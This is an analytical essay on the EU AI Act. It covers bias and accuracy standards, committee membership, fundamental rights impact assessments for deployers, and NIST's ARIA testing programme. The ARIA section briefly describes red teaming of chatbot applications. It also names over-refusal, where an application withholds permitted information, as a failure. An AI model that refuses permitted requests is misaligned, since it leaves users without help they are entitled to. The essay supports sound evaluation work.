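The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, covers only bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, a narrower scope than its subject suggests. There is a technical reason for such a qualifier, since statisticians use "bias" for any systematic tendency, and some tendencies are the purpose of the system. A hiring tool, for example, ought to favour people who can do the job.

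But the people whom the system assesses have no say in this definition. An employer may be content with a tool that gives preference to recent graduates, and the provider may have designed it to do so. Neither company would then regard the disadvantage to older applicants as unwanted, so on a literal reading the standard might not cover it. Discrimination law would still apply regardless. It would be safer to define unwanted bias by its effects on people, or at least to include any difference that equality law might prohibit.

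Providers also need data to find bias. New York's auditors often didn't know applicants' race or sex, and European companies face tighter limits on collecting information about ethnicity, health or religion. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. Regulation 2026/1744 relaxes the limits slightly by extending this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. A city could therefore use such data to check a model it had bought, although the new permission doesn't require anyone to check for bias.

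### One accuracy requirement, worked through

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must state that level, and the metrics it used, in the instructions. The Act sets no figure, which is understandable because the rule covers uses as different as exam marking and border control.

An imaginary company sells a program that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". It tests the program on 2,000 past applicants, 400 of whom recruiters had judged suitable. Of the 200 applicants aged 55 or older, 40 were suitable. The program picks 288 of the 360 suitable younger applicants and 20 of the 40 suitable older ones. It also wrongly picks 144 younger applicants and 8 older ones.

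| Measure | Everyone | Under 55 | 55 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 87.8% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Suitable applicants picked for interview | 77.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Picked applicants who were suitable | 67.0% | 66.7% | 71.4% |

The company could put 87.8% accuracy in its instructions. That figure is correct but unimpressive, because a program that rejected everybody would be right 80% of the time. Reporting accuracy by age group barely helps, since the figures are 88% and 86%, even though the program rejects half of the suitable older applicants and only a fifth of the suitable younger ones. Accuracy hides this difference because most applicants are unsuitable and the program readily rejects older people, including suitable ones. The third row even makes older applicants look better served. Amsterdam faced a similar conflict between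 measures.

The company made several other choices before it calculated anything. It used recruiters' past judgements as the right answers, so if recruiters had undervalued older applicants, those applicants fare worse than the table shows. It chose whose applications to test, and results from German engineering firms may not apply to hotels in Spain. It chose to examine age but not disability. The Act requires performance figures on particular groups only when "appropriate", and the company would normally be the first to decide when that is.

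The draft risk standard would add a criterion for acceptable risk, but the company would write it. The program passes if the criterion is accuracy of at least 85%, but fails if suitable applicants in every age group must have at least four-fifths of the best group's chance of an interview, because one group's chance is 50% and the best group's is 80%, a ratio of 0.63. Either criterion is objective in the sense that two people would get the same result from the same data.

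If JTC 21 removed this freedom and set a pass mark of 90% accuracy for all hiring software, the company could meet it without improving the program, by raising the score that an applicant needs for an interview. If the program then picked 252 suitable younger applicants and 12 suitable older ones, and wrongly picked only 36 younger and 2 older ones, its accuracy would rise to 91.3%. But the share of suitable older applicants who got an interview would fall from 50% to 30%, making the program worse for the group it already served worst.

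### Whether a standard should set the limit

Gornet and Maxwell argue that whether a system violates somebody's rights depends on the context, and that a judge has to decide it. In their view, standards should therefore supply methods and vocabulary, such as a definition of "false positive rate" and a way to measure it. They should not set thresholds for acceptable interference with rights or settle trade-offs between rights.

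In product safety, doctors and chemists can agree on how much lead in a toy is dangerous, and the answer is the same across Europe. But when a public authority interferes with a right such as privacy, a court asks whether it had a legitimate aim, whether it could have achieved that aim less intrusively, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Police might reasonably accept one false match in a thousand while searching for a kidnapped child. The same rate could be unacceptable if they were scanning the crowd at a demonstration, so a committee can't set a single acceptable rate for both uses.

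Some existing standards stay within these limits. For example, ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to compare biometric errors between demographic groups. A court can use measurements made under it and still reach its own conclusion.

The weakness in the argument is that someone other than a judge has to choose a threshold before the system can run. If the standard doesn't set one, the provider or deployer does. A court will review the choice only if someone brings a case, and people can't sue over a decision they don't know about, such as the British police's choice of threshold. Even if a claimant wins, the ruling comes after the harm and usually covers only one deployment of one system.

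Gornet and Maxwell's position still seems better than a general numerical limit. A provider's own choice can be challenged. If the same choice appeared in a harmonised standard, it would come with a presumption of conformity, and an authority would have to argue against the standard as well as the company. The presumption doesn't cover discrimination law, so a rejected applicant could still sue over a tool with a CE mark. But a judge who knows little about software may be inclined to trust a product that meets a recognised European standard.

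This makes it important that outsiders can see what the provider chose. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. Standards bodies could decide what a contested idea such as fairness requires, but they lack the democratic authority to do so. They could write down whatever people already agree on, but that agreement tends to be vague, so developers would quietly make the hard decisions. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer a third option, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the use of the system would use that information to make the value judgements.

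In the hiring example, the company would have to publish the whole table under such a standard, as well as the number of older applicants in the test and the cut-off score. An employer, a trade union or an equality body could then see that the program rejects half of the suitable older applicants, and would not need to accept the company's view of what is appropriate.

The Cornell students found few audits in New York, which is a warning against relying on disclosure. Provider disclosure should work somewhat better, because the figures would come with the product and a company can't easily sell high-risk software in Europe without instructions. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about a system through the national authority that supervises the market. But disclosure only gives people the means to object, and a small employer may not understand the table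 or may not care.

### Who sits on the committee

It matters who writes standards, partly because even a purely technical standard involves value judgements, such as which groups a provider must test and how much it must publish. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants name their clients.

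The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in JTC 21, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is hard to assess because the Commission also said it had no official statistics and no access to the experts' professional affiliations, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. "Independents" might include consultants who work for technology companies, which is what the complaint was about. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send a volunteer to one in five.

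The Commission fairly pointed out that engineers from industry know what is technically possible and that companies will be the main users of the standards. A committee without these engineers would probably write requirements that nobody could meet. The Commission also reported that outsiders hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

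The EU funds four organisations, which have special status under EU law, to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation. The sums are modest. The trade union confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work. None of the four focuses mainly on fundamental rights, and a welfare claimant or a person whom police have wrongly matched isn't obviously a consumer or a worker. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights do take part. The adamleonsmith blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status that can comment on drafts, but the national standards bodies have the votes.

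The public enquiry gives anyone a real opportunity to comment, as the reaction to the first draft of EN 18286 showed. But by then a draft may run to dozens of pages of dense definitions, and its basic approach is hard to change. Under pressure to finish, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that draft AI standards could skip the second vote if they passed the first, which saves months but removes a chance to object.

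The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission thinks the ruling applies to a standard only after the Commission has cited it, and that drafts and minutes can stay confidential. That reading is defensible, but it gives outsiders a right to see the rules only when they can no longer do much to change them.

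The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But two days later she called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing participants' affiliations would be an easy first step. It would settle the argument about who takes part without revealing any company's secrets.

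### Profiles for particular sectors

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring one set of standards to work for every high-risk system, from exam marking to border control, while also taking account of the setting in which a system can do harm. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, said the standards should apply across sectors and also be prescriptive enough to be useful. The Commission's checklist for its final review likewise calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. A general standard can meet these demands most easily by prescribing steps, because a hospital supplier and a bank can follow the same steps, but a specific metric will suit some organisations and not others.

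A sector profile could relieve this tension by specifying, for one kind of use, what the general standard leaves open. A profile for hiring software could require providers to report the share of suitable applicants who get an interview, by age, sex and disability where data allow, at the cut-off the employer will use. It could also set a minimum number of people in each group and explain how to test the software with paired applications when data on a group don't exist. Companies would know what to measure, and the 87.8% in the example would no longer be enough.

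Profiles like this would mostly be compatible with Gornet and Maxwell's argument, because they could specify how to measure discrimination without setting how much of it is lawful. Limits may also be reasonable in a narrow enough field, as with those the FDA has proposed for oximeters. A limit would be much harder to justify in hiring, because people disagree about what makes someone suitable for a job, whereas an oximeter that reads too high is dangerous for anybody.

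Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) discuss these sector-specific, or "vertical", standards in *Making digital regulation work*, a study of the difficulties the Act creates for providers. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and would probably gain from more detailed requirements, but the same detail would also help inspectors and rejected applicants.

Profiles would take time to write, since JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general documents. Settings also differ within a sector, as experience with the Epic sepsis model showed, so hospitals would still need local tests even with a profile. And if a few suppliers wrote the profile for their own industry, with fewer outsiders involved than JTC 21 has now, it could be weaker than the general standard.

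The EU has taken a step in this direction, though only for products. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the Commission must ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the safety law for their product at the same time. This will help makers of medical devices and lifts, products that already have their own sector laws and experienced inspectors. The duty doesn't extend to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, welfare and policing. The Commission could send a separate request for those, or write the rules itself as "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are late or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

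## Fundamental rights impact assessments before deployment

When a provider checks a product for its CE mark, it judges the product for its intended purpose. The provider doesn't know who lives in the towns that will buy the product, how many staff will read the output, or what will happen to someone if the system makes a mistake about them. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system on people, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. Few organisations have much practice at writing these assessments, and the Act requires less than the name suggests.

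### Who must assess

The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system for one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, and systems that detect financial fraud are exempt.

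The duty to write an assessment has a large gap, since it applies to a city council that screens job applicants with AI but not to an ordinary company using the same software. It also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product such as a medical device.

A provider can also take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that providers may apply this exception too broadly. For example, software that infers an asylum seeker's origin from speech might count as preparatory, although an uncorrected error could lead officials to reject a genuine claim.

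A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, and must update its assessment if any part goes out of date. It sends the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, unless that authority has allowed emergency use of the system. The deployer doesn't have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of the assessment in a public EU database, except for uses in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

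The 2026 amendments left these duties almost intact. The main change, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that a deployer's rights assessment may now refer to or copy relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that some industry groups had wanted to abolish the rights assessment. ECNL itself had recommended allowing cross-references.

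The Commission must also supply a questionnaire for deployers to fill in, but no final version appears to exist yet. In November 2026, the Commission was collecting comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked for public consultation on the questionnaire.

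### A town ranks its housing applicants

Suppose a town has 2,000 households waiting for social housing and 100 flats a year to offer them. It buys a model that ranks households by urgency. The provider has tested the model on 20,000 past applications from large cities, reported its accuracy by sex, age and nationality, and added the CE mark. The town must now complete the six items in Article 27.

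| Required item | The town's answer | What the provider's file could not contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the deployer will use the system | Officers offer each empty flat to the highest-ranked household it suits | The shortage of flats, which means that a household ranked 300th gets nothing this year |
| Period and frequency of use | Every Monday, for two years | The town's timetable |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All 2,000 households, including 60 without a settled address, many of them in a women's refuge | The refuge and the number of people in this position |
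| Specific risks of harm to them | The model uses address history, so it may rank these 60 too low | How often this happens to the town's own applicants |
| Human oversight | Two officers check the top 20 names each week, following the provider's instructions | The number of officers and the time they have |
| Measures if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | The head of housing can suspend the model, and applicants can ask an officer to rank them by hand within ten days | Who has the power to act, and how quickly |

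The provider could have warned that missing addresses lower a household's score. Only the town could connect that warning to the refuge.

To find out how serious the risk is, the town could run the model on last year's list, which officers ranked by hand. Suppose 80 of the officers' 100 most urgent households also appear in the model's top 100. Those 80 include 77 of the 85 urgent households with a settled address (91%), but only three of the 15 without one (20%). The second percentage is rough because the group is so small, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The provider's figures by sex, age and nationality might not have revealed it.

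Article 27 doesn't require this test. The town has to describe specific risks, but it could write that people with unusual housing histories may receive less accurate scores, and give no figures. The town also doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. FRA treats reducing risks as an essential part of the assessment but acknowledges that Article 27 doesn't explicitly say so.

The officers' weekly check would not help much either. They can remove a household that doesn't belong in the top 20, but they never look at a family the model has wrongly ranked 900th. By the time that family complains, someone else will be living in the flat. The town would do better to have an officer read all 60 files and to promise the next suitable flat to anyone it has wrongly passed over.

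If the town later merges its waiting list with a neighbour's, it must update the assessment. A third town with the same model could save work by reusing the assessment, but if that town has no refuge and many seasonal farm workers, the assessment would cover the wrong people.

### What providers and deployers overlook

FRA's evidence comes from interviews with 38 people between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six worked for providers or deployers and 12 were outside experts. They discussed systems for asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also heard from 18 members of the public.

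None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. More of them knew about discrimination than in FRA's 2020 research, but they did not always act on it. One organisation measured its hiring system's bias by age and gender but introduced no new measures or policies as a result.

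They tended to miss the right most closely connected to the system's purpose. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, nobody working on policing mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody working on public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, which would be central to the housing example. The provider of a system that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then said that the system's evidence might influence the asylum decision. An expert pointed out that if such software misidentified a dialect, officials would presume that the applicant was lying.

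These are small groups, with three providers and deployers in policing and eight in public benefits, and FRA doesn't claim they are representative. The interviews also took place before the duty applied and before anyone had a template. But organisations that agree to discuss their systems with a rights agency are probably more careful than most, so the typical deployer may be less prepared.

The list of rights to consider is also long. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect other rights too. To keep the task manageable, FRA suggests starting with privacy and data protection, equality, and access to an effective remedy, which should always be checked, then adding the rights that matter for the particular use.

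### Fifteen Dutch trials

The Dutch government has had its own assessment, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), since 2021. Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry. The four parts of the English version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment* (2022), cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and methods it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights the algorithm infringes. For each right, the team considers how serious the interference is and whether the benefits justify it. Article 27 does not directly require organisations to address why they want the algorithm or whether its benefits justify the interference.

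In 2023, teams at 15 organisations, including municipalities, provinces and the tax administration, tried the assessment with help from outside moderators. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants generally liked it, including those who had doubted its value. Participants heard how colleagues in other roles had made decisions about the algorithm, and organisations that invited an outside developer understood their own software better. Some discussions exposed ethical problems serious enough for the organisation to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake.

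The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, though this was not always enough. With the recommended four to eight participants, that is 20 to 40 hours of staff time, plus preparation. A small town could spare this time for a system that decides who gets a home. Some developers complained about the time and said they would have to charge for it.

There are good reasons to discount the enthusiasm. The organisations had volunteered, and the organisers struggled to find enough of them. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made anyone less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm. Utrecht University was also evaluating a tool it had written. The evaluation mostly records what participants thought of the process, so it provides little evidence about whether anybody affected by the algorithms was better off.

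Almost all the algorithms were already built or in use, which makes it harder to change course. Article 27 improves on this by requiring an assessment before first use. But a town that has already signed a contract and announced a launch date will also be reluctant to decide against going ahead, so it would be better to start the assessment before buying the system.

### Two methods that go further than the Act

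In December 2025, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which covers Article 27 and is mainly for public authorities. It divides the work into five phases, includes a questionnaire, and adds several things that the Article leaves out. According to ETUC, the guide treats the assessment as a milestone in deciding whether to deploy a system, calls for judging how severe and likely each harm is, and involves affected people or others who can speak for them. It also covers monitoring and publication. In the housing example, staff from the refuge would take part, and applicants could read the result.

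The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own non-binding method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights. The method has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people it may affect, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing harm and providing remedies. The organisation using the method repeats the process as circumstances change.

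HUDERIA's first element is its most useful addition because it includes an early judgement about whether AI suits the problem at all. The town might decide that its real problem is a shortage of flats, which no ranking can solve, or that a simple published points system would be fairer and easier to challenge.

Any method that asks for judgements of severity and likelihood can bring back the problem with averages. If the town scored every right from 1 to 10 and took the mean, good results on privacy could cancel out a serious risk of discrimination. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, avoids this by using a four-level scale for the likelihood and severity of harm to each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights (explained in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance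 pricing*). The note is not official EU guidance, but the Commission would do well to include the same rule in its questionnaire.

### Objections to self-assessment

A town that wants to use a model has an interest in finding that the model is safe. Defenders of Article 27 can reply that only the town knows the facts, since an outside inspector would have to ask it about its refuge, its officers and its complaints procedure. The town also has to put its answers in writing and send them to an authority, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen any harm. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents and can sometimes ask the authority to organise technical tests.

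This reply depends on somebody reading the documents. The Act doesn't require the authority to check each assessment. FRA has found that some data protection authorities already lack the resources for their existing work, and concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent, properly funded oversight. Straatman and colleagues propose a cheaper safeguard, a moderator with no stake in the case, whom small organisations could borrow from a government-wide pool. Inspection would still be needed, because a moderator can ask awkward questions but can't stop the project.

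Article 27 also doesn't require the deployer to consult the people it identifies as at risk. FRA only encourages deployers to involve them, and some organisations in the Dutch trials questioned what a citizens' panel would add. Consultation takes time, volunteers may not be typical, and people in a refuge may not want to discuss their housing history with officials. But the town doesn't need a large survey, because one conversation with the refuge's manager could reveal the address problem before anyone ran a test. Consultation should be mandatory at least when a public body decides who gets a home or an income.

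Consultation may still change nothing, as Amsterdam's benefit recipients found. A duty to publish their objections and answer each one would let elected councillors see which ones officials had overridden, though it would not give recipients a veto.

Staff may also treat the questionnaire as a form to get through. Straatman and colleagues found that organisations often didn't know when an answer was good enough, and worried that some would write whatever they thought was expected. They insist that their assessment "does not test; it facilitates". A bad result is a reason to revise or stop a project, but a good result doesn't prove that the organisation should proceed. Organisations are now allowed to copy from data protection assessments, which adds to the risk because those assessments may barely cover rights such as education or housing.

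Yet several of the people FRA interviewed asked for a template, with good reason. Without one, most had failed to think of the rights most relevant to their work, and a checklist can fix that. It works less well for judging how serious a risk is, so the questionnaire should require facts that staff can't copy from the provider's brochure. These could include how many people in each group are on the town's own list, what happened when staff tried the model on past cases, whom they consulted, and what result would make the town stop. An inspector could at least easily spot any answer left blank.

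### Complaints and explanations after harm

The Act also gives individuals two routes once a system is in use. People can use these only if they know about the system, so Article 26 requires deployers to tell them when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Such notice would be new in some places. Two deployers told FRA that asylum applicants didn't know officials were using AI to search for information about their countries of origin. One added that applicants therefore couldn't challenge the use of AI itself on appeal.

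Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be the person affected, so the refuge could complain on behalf of its residents. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The Article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. Data protection law is stronger because the regulator must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it doesn't deal with the complaint.

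Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Private employers are covered, so a rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation even where the employer had no duty to write an assessment. EU and national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

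Suppose a woman in the refuge learns that she is 900th on the list. If her place on the list counts as a decision, the town would have to tell her that a model ranked her and that her address history lowered her score. It should count as one, since the ranking determines who gets a home. But the town could argue that it hasn't refused her a flat, only not offered her one yet, and she might need a court to settle the question.

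The explanation wouldn't oblige the town to rank her again. She would have to seek that through its complaints procedure or national law. She also wouldn't learn from the explanation that the model had missed 12 of the 15 urgent households without a settled address, because an explanation of one decision doesn't reveal a pattern. An equality body could request the town's assessment and look for one, but the assessment wouldn't contain the figure if the town had never run the test.

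## Testing AI in the field under a common method

A town that buys a housing model has to test it on its own applicants to learn how it ranks the women in the local refuge, just as a hospital has to check a sepsis model on its own patients. But if every town and hospital invents its own test, nobody can compare the results, and many will not test at all. In June 2024, NIST, the US institute that compares facial recognition algorithms, announced a programme to standardise the method of testing across different settings, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

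### Three levels and three scenarios

ARIA tests an application, such as a travel chatbot, at three levels. In model testing, a script sends fixed prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday task until they have what they need, then fill in a questionnaire. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) specifies a single interface that hides each application's identity from the testers.

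The pilot had three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the user wants | Example of a failure | Risk it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without spoilers | The application reveals a plot twist | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A meal that suits a particular diet | The recipe includes an allergen | Faulty personalisation, such as harmful bias |
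| Pathfinder | Travel plans | The application invents a landmark | Confident false statements |

An application also breaks the rules if it withholds information it is allowed to give. Without that condition, a chatbot that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

These scenarios are proxies that let testers attack an application hundreds of times without putting anyone's medical records at risk, and they give every application the same task. But an application that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a patient's diagnosis. NIST planned to check in each round how well the scenarios represent the real risks. Waters, who helped to design ARIA, warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that a poor proxy can lead people to optimise for the wrong outcome.

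A common script can still include particular people. The meal planner's prompts start with a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then change the guest to a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. The travel prompts include a question about how a trip to Baltimore changes if a friend uses a wheelchair. But the script covers only the people its writers thought of, whereas field testers bring their own diets and travel plans.

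### How the index combines judgements

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Trained annotators read users' conversations with the applications and answered set questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given outdated information. They had to judge only what was in the conversation, without guessing at the user's intentions. NIST (2025) reports seven annotators, 508 conversations and 1,582 annotations.

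Red teamers and field testers gave their views in questionnaires. The field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and whether it included anything they wanted to avoid. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the show. Their answers about this likelihood come closest to measuring what people do with the output, but the index doesn't include them.

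The Contextual Robustness Index converts the answers it uses into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls its structure a measurement tree because each score summarises the more detailed scores below it. For the travel application, field testing scored 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users, an average of 2.36. Red teaming scored 3.52 from annotators and 2.24 from users, an average of 2.88. Model testing scored 0.72, from annotators alone. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, 2.88.

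| | Travel | TV | Meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Comparisons within a column are more useful than comparisons across columns, which cannot rank the applications because each one does a different task. Annotators thought the meal planner did badly on the scripted prompts, while field testers were fairly content with it. A single score would have hidden this difference. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts poorly, or that the script may not resemble real use. A user with a nut allergy would want to know which explanation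 is right.

Because the overall score is the highest of the three, a good result at one level can't cancel out a bad one at another. Lower in the tree, the index still averages scores. The field testers' score is the median of five questions, and for the meal planner the five scores were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59. The 3.33 was for whether the application's information conflicted with the tester's diet. If that score had been 10, the worst possible, the median would still have been 2.03. Testers who got unsuitable recipes would probably have given lower ratings for helpfulness too, though. Readers would also see the 10 if they checked one level down the tree.

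### A small pilot and what followed

The pilot had 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. If a failure affects one user in a hundred, there is an 83% chance that none of 19 testers will encounter it. With 300 testers, that chance falls to about 5%. A group that makes up 3% of the population would on average account for fewer than one of the 19 testers. The pilot therefore demonstrated a procedure but was too small to establish how safe an application was for any minority.

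NIST and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The index has no measure of uncertainty yet, which is another reason not to use it to rank models. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a small sample and went directly into the overall score. The pilot index also covers only validity and reliability, not fairness. After testing, NIST decided which questions would count towards the index, but it wants to decide this at the design stage in future.

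Trained annotators struggled to say whether an application had broken a rule, even though this sounds like a factual question. They recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and couldn't tell in another 111 cases. NIST also published calibrated figures of 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers in the first count and 18% in the second.

NIST said the first full evaluation would involve far more people than the pilot, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published results from one. Instead, it has been producing guidance for others, including a planning manual, released in September 2026, that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use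 to design an assessment around its own goals.

ARIA has no pass mark, and NIST says it is not for certification or oversight. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that agencies and industries would later be able to tailor the scores to their own tolerance for risk. This is close to Gornet and Maxwell's view that standards should supply methods and let others set the limits. Tailoring would work best if organisations also published the untailored scores, because otherwise a vendor could choose weights that suited its product.

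### Measuring what happens after the output

Reva Schwartz, who led the writing of ARIA's design document, has since argued for testing on a much larger scale. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, because second-order effects also depend on what people do with an output, as the British chatbot trial showed.

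Schwartz and colleagues want field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks. Evaluators would randomly assign people to different versions of the system where possible and keep logs as well as survey answers. Repeated sessions matter because a questionnaire given straight after one conversation can't detect harms such as losing a skill through relying on a chatbot.

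Schwartz and colleagues say this kind of testing needs institutions that don't yet exist. They propose testing hubs staffed by experts from universities, industry and civil society. Organisations would bring their questions to the hubs, members of the public would help define what matters and take part in the tests, and independent testers would make the results more credible. Several of the authors work for organisations that could expect to do some of this testing, which gives them a conflict of interest, but a supplier that tests its own product has a stronger one.

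The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is an early attempt at such a hub. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe plans for panels of thousands of people who would work through realistic tasks online and report how they used the AI, worked around it or gave up on it. Scripted chatbots would run the same tasks for comparison. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which two of FRAME's organisers helped write, argues that independent verifiers should serve more than the leading AI companies and consider risks other than catastrophic ones. So far FRAME has a detailed design but little published evidence of what its tests can find.

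### The news classifier with too many false positives

A much smaller project shows why testers need to ask users what a good result is. Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy*, published in February 2026, describes a classifier that researchers built with Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy group. The group tracks criminal cases against people over pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. The classifier scores news articles for relevance and sends the group any that score above 0.5. From November 2024, the group's staff labelled each article they received as relevant or not.

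Nearly 40% of the articles the model returned were irrelevant. The researchers called this the false positive rate and thought the model was barely better than chance, but a false positive rate is the share of all irrelevant articles that the model wrongly returns. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate articles are relevant, and the model returns 40 articles, of which 24 are relevant. Then 40% of the returned articles are irrelevant, but the false positive rate is only 1.6%, or 16 of the 970 irrelevant articles. Choosing 40 articles at random would find about one relevant article.

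The researchers first retrained the model on the staff's labels. They report that its false positive rate fell from 55% to 10% but do not explain why the starting figure differs from the earlier 40%. Much of the original error came from words such as "midwives", which were common in real coverage but absent from the first training data.

The researchers then compared the retrained model, which counts words, with four larger language models. In this test, the simple model had a false positive rate of 12%. The two best language models had rates of 7% but took 31 and 105 times as long to run. Another took 353 times as long and had a rate of 23%. The researchers and Pregnancy Justice decided that the small improvement did not justify the environmental impact. That impact may have been tiny, since they reported emissions in milligrams of carbon dioxide, but a simple model is also easier for a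 small organisation to run.

Finally, the researchers considered raising the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8, which would have removed more irrelevant articles but also missed some relevant ones. When they asked Pregnancy Justice about this choice, the staff said they wanted the false positives, which the researchers had spent months trying to remove. Articles about related policy debates and criminal cases helped the staff understand the background to the prosecutions they tracked.

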